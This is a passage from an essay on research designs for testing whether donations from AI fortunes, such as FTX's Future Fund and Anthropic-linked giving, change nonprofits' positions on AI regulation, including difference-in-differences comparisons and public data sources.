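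No one appears to have published an experiment in which researchers tell people about a charitable pledge from an AI fortune and then measure their support for AI laws. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run, but it would test only how people respond when they learn of a gift, not how the gift affects the groups that receive it.

### Following grantees and similar groups

A second study could follow AI policy nonprofits over several years. Researchers would record each group's position on the same set of rules every year and note when it received money from an AI fortune. They would then compare how positions changed among funded groups with how they changed among similar unfunded ones, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

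In an invented example, 40 percent of both kinds of group support strong rules before the gifts:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded groups | 40% | 45% | +5 points |
| Unfunded groups | 40% | 60% | +20 points |

*estimated effect = (45 − 40) − (60 − 40) = −15 points*

The share of funded groups that support strong rules rose to 45 percent. If they would otherwise have changed as much as the unfunded groups did, it would have risen to 60 percent. In that case, the money displaced some of the demand for regulation even though demand rose.

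The estimate depends on that "if". Donors may have selected groups whose leaders were already cautious and would have changed little anyway, in which case the −15 points measures the donors' taste. Researchers can reduce this problem in several ways:

- They can check whether the funded and unfunded groups were changing at the same rate in the years *before* the gifts. If they weren't, the comparison is unreliable.
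- They can match each funded group with unfunded groups of similar size, age and earlier positions.
- They can compare grantees with applicants that the donor almost funded, if the donor will share its scores.
- They can study gifts that took the recipients by surprise.

Walsh (2025), in *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, combined several of these. She studied gifts from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott to 567 nonprofits, which didn't know the money was coming and could spend it as they liked. The average gift was $8.4 million, nearly as much as a typical recipient's yearly income. Walsh matched each recipient with four nonprofits that had similar spending, donations, grantmaking and staff numbers, and found the two groups had followed parallel trends from 2012 until the gifts arrived.

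Within two years, recipients had spent slightly more than the whole gift. They had also attracted additional donations from other people worth 64 percent of it. Chief executives' pay rose by 9 percent. Walsh did not measure opinions, but a study of AI groups could use the same method with policy positions as the outcome. Her results also suggest that if one AI donor's gift brings in others, the grantee may depend less on the first donor than the size of the grant implies.

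Surprise gifts are useful as evidence because a group can't soften its demands to win money it doesn't expect. But gifts from AI donors are rarely a surprise. Many unfunded groups hope for money from Anthropic's staff and may already be careful about what they say. If they are censoring themselves too, comparing them with funded groups will make displacement look smaller than it is. Using groups that have publicly refused AI money, such as METR, as the comparison would avoid this problem, but these groups are unusual in other ways.

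The field is also small. With 20 funded and 20 unfunded groups, the number supporting strong rules in the example would rise from 8 to 9 among the funded groups and from 8 to 12 among the unfunded ones. The effect of −15 points would then be a difference of three organisations, and a new director at a single group could change the result.

Percentages can also hide the effect of funding that keeps groups open. Suppose 100 groups receive funding, and 45 of them support strong rules. Without the money, 30 would have closed, and 60 percent of the remaining 70, or 42 groups, would have supported strong rules. The funding lowered the share of groups that support strong rules from 60 to 45 percent, but raised their number from 42 to 45. A researcher should therefore compare the numbers of groups and staff as well as percentages.

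Some of the data needed for such a study already exist. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 federal rules and requests for information about AI, and analysed 2,664 of those comments. They sorted the commenters by type and recorded the evidence each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others. Civil society groups, universities and government bodies cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues concluded that comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators by flooding them with information.

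Tran and colleagues didn't sort commenters by funder or measure how strict a rule each one wanted. Another team could do both, and could repeat the text comparison in *Hall of Mirrors* on AI rules alone. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and dropped the 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. The remaining comments would therefore show what organisations want but very little about what the public wants.

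### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A third approach is to study what happens when funding suddenly appears or disappears for reasons unrelated to the grantees. The clearest case in AI safety is the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange launched in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the fund planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year and had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June.

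FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned and said the fund probably wouldn't honour its promises. About $90 million in promised grants would never arrive, according to Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*.

Grantees fared very differently. Korbinian Kettnaker, who was studying the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, had won $158,000 for his doctorate but hadn't received it, and he had to leave in February 2023. 1Day Sooner, a health nonprofit, had received $350,000 in August and decided not to spend it for the time being. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, had already turned down $7.5 million after its own checks.

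Recipients who had already been paid worried they would have to return the money. In the United States, a bankruptcy court can order the return of payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy and of some older payments. FTX's new managers eventually collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them, as the *FTX examiner report* describes. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

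A researcher could use the collapse of FTX to compare groups whose grants had arrived by November 2022 with groups still waiting for theirs. Because the same donor had chosen both, differences between them should be less affected by how the groups were selected. If the money had been discouraging groups from pressing for regulation, those that lost it should have made stronger demands. If it had been funding their advocacy, they should have commented on fewer rules and met fewer legislators. The researcher would have to measure how often a group spoke as well as what it asked for, because a group that closes makes no demands.

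Several things would blur the result:

- *Other money.* Open Philanthropy offered to consider FTX grantees that worked in its areas, and Open Philanthropy also recommended $753,162 to help affected individuals change careers.
- *Damage to the comparison groups.* In Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it announced a temporary pause in most of its grants for work on the long-term future. Groups that had never taken FTX money therefore lost funding too.
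- *Fear of repayment.* Groups that had received their grants may have kept quiet, or kept the money in the bank, until the legal risk had passed.
- *ChatGPT.* OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy, and politicians everywhere became more interested in AI.

The amount of money may also have been too small to reveal much. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that FTX gave or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, but $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic. The rest averaged less than $500,000 per organisation, and much of it paid for research rather than campaigning.

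Losing FTX's money did not stop at least one large grantee from advocating for regulation. The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022, and the bankrupt company later demanded its records. The center's advocacy arm still co-sponsored SB 1047, the stricter of California's two AI safety bills. But the center also had large grants from the grantmaker Moskovitz funds, so its case doesn't show what a group with no other donor would do.

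No published study appears to have measured how the collapse affected grantees' policy work. Someone could still measure this, because the groups' old comments and reports remain available.

### The money released by Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's listing provides the opposite test, a sudden gain. The restrictions on most holders' shares last until about mid-May 2027 but could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results, according to Canelakes. The date is useful to researchers because it depends on stock market arrangements and not on anything a campaign group does.

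The study would compare groups likely to receive a lot of this money with groups that are not. An AI safety nonprofit whose donors include many Anthropic employees is highly exposed to the listing, while a consumer group that refuses such donations is hardly exposed. If displacement occurs, the exposed groups should start asking for weaker rules, relative to the others, once employees can give. If the money supports regulation, they should ask for stronger rules or campaign harder for what they already want.

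A baseline for this comparison is hard to choose because nonprofits already expect the money and are preparing for it. Pollard reports that such expectations led Coefficient Giving in July 2026 to raise its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends health charities, to $1 billion. A campaign group that hopes for a gift may change its tone long before the gift arrives and then change nothing in May 2027, so a study that started in April would miss the effect. Researchers should go back at least to January 2026, when Amodei published the founders' pledge, and use the groups' statements from that time as a record of what they wanted.

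That long period helps separate two causes. If exposed groups softened their demands in 2026, the hope of money was probably the cause. If they softened them only after the grants arrived, the cause is more likely to be growth, new staff or fear of losing what they now had.

Changes in Anthropic's share price affect how much donors can give. The Public Benefit Fund, the staff pledges and the company's match lost about $12 billion in value between 19 and 23 November. Such changes would be hard to use as a test of displacement, though, because a strict AI bill could lower the price and energise campaigners in the same week. A researcher who then found campaigners asking for more while donors had less to give might wrongly conclude that donations had been holding the campaigners back.

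Money can sit in donor-advised funds for years, so the study should use the date a group receives or learns of a grant, not the date the donor gives up the shares.

### Grant agreements and internal messages

Statistics can suggest that funding changed a group's demands without showing how. Documents can, provided that researchers get more than the final report. For each grant, they would want:

1. the agreement, including any limits on what the group may say or do
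2. the messages exchanged while the donor and the group were negotiating
3. drafts of the group's policy proposals from before and after the grant
4. minutes of the board meetings that approved the changes

If a group drafted a demand for liability, someone warned by email that it would upset a donor, and the published version left it out, that would be very strong evidence of self-censorship. If the group changed the draft because a lawyer found a mistake, that would be evidence against self-censorship. Megan Ming Francis used similar records, in her case letters and minutes, to study the Garland Fund's influence on the NAACP, though she and John Fabian Witt still disagree about how to interpret the letters.

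The clearest evidence of displacement in a grant agreement would be a non-disparagement term, which forbids one party to criticise the other. Grant agreements are usually private, so outsiders can't tell how often AI donors ask for such terms, if they ever do. Researchers would also need to compare a donor's agreements with different kinds of grantee, because a ban on criticism is more suspicious if it appears only in contracts with groups that work on AI law. If it appears in every contract, including those with malaria charities, it may be standard legal wording.

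Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its gifts for elections, which limited how the group could campaign but didn't require it to seek weaker laws. The ban's late disclosure is more instructive. It became public only after Transformer asked about the gift. If a condition on a well-publicised $20 million gift could stay hidden for two months, conditions on smaller grants may never become public.

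Courts sometimes force the release of such documents. In October 2023, FTX asked a bankruptcy court for permission to demand the Center for AI Safety's records of payments, communications and agreements with the company, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. FTX wanted to trace money rather than study influence, but a case like this can put useful documents on the court record.

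Lawsuits and leaks produce a biased sample, however, because they mostly expose organisations already in trouble. Asking randomly selected grantees to give their agreements to a university, which could publish totals without naming anyone, would reduce this bias. Groups with embarrassing agreements would be the most likely to refuse, so the university should also report how many refused. Even if the documents showed nothing improper, grantees might still be censoring themselves.

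No published study appears to have applied any of these four designs to AI funding and policy positions. In the closest work, Tran and colleagues studied AI comments without looking at funding, and Walsh studied gifts in other fields.

### Which data are public

Researchers who want to try could start with four public sources:

| Source | What anyone can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits' tax returns | Income, spending, senior staff's pay and grants to other groups | Usually the donors' names |
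| Funders' grant databases | Recipients, amounts and often the purpose | Rejected applicants and most conditions |
| Federal lobbying records | The client, the lobbyists and the subjects they discuss | Usually what the client wants |
| Comments on federal rules | The commenter's name and arguments | The commenter's funders |

Lobbying records can name a subject without showing which policy the client wants. One registration, filed with the Clerk of the House of Representatives, lists "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Governance" and export controls among its subjects. A company that wanted mandatory testing and one that wanted to prevent it could both write that. To tell them apart, researchers would have to combine the records with public letters, testimony and positions on particular bills.

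Funders publish grant databases voluntarily and can take them down. The Future Fund's website is gone, and Howcroft had to use archived copies to count its grants. Anyone who plans to study the effects of AI money should save the current databases now.

The largest gap in the evidence may be the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, doesn't have to file the yearly public documents that the tax authorities require of nonprofits, and the same is true of an LLC it owns. The Fund could therefore withhold the names of its recipients and of the groups it turned down, as well as the size and date of each grant and any conditions. Charities that received grants would report the income, but usually without publicly naming the Fund.

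Anthropic has said it will disclose more about how it governs the Fund and about the growth targets that would add to its shares. Neither disclosure would identify who received money, so researchers would also need a public list of grants with their dates and conditions. A confidential list of rejected applicants would be even more useful, because those groups are the natural comparison for the ones Anthropic funds.
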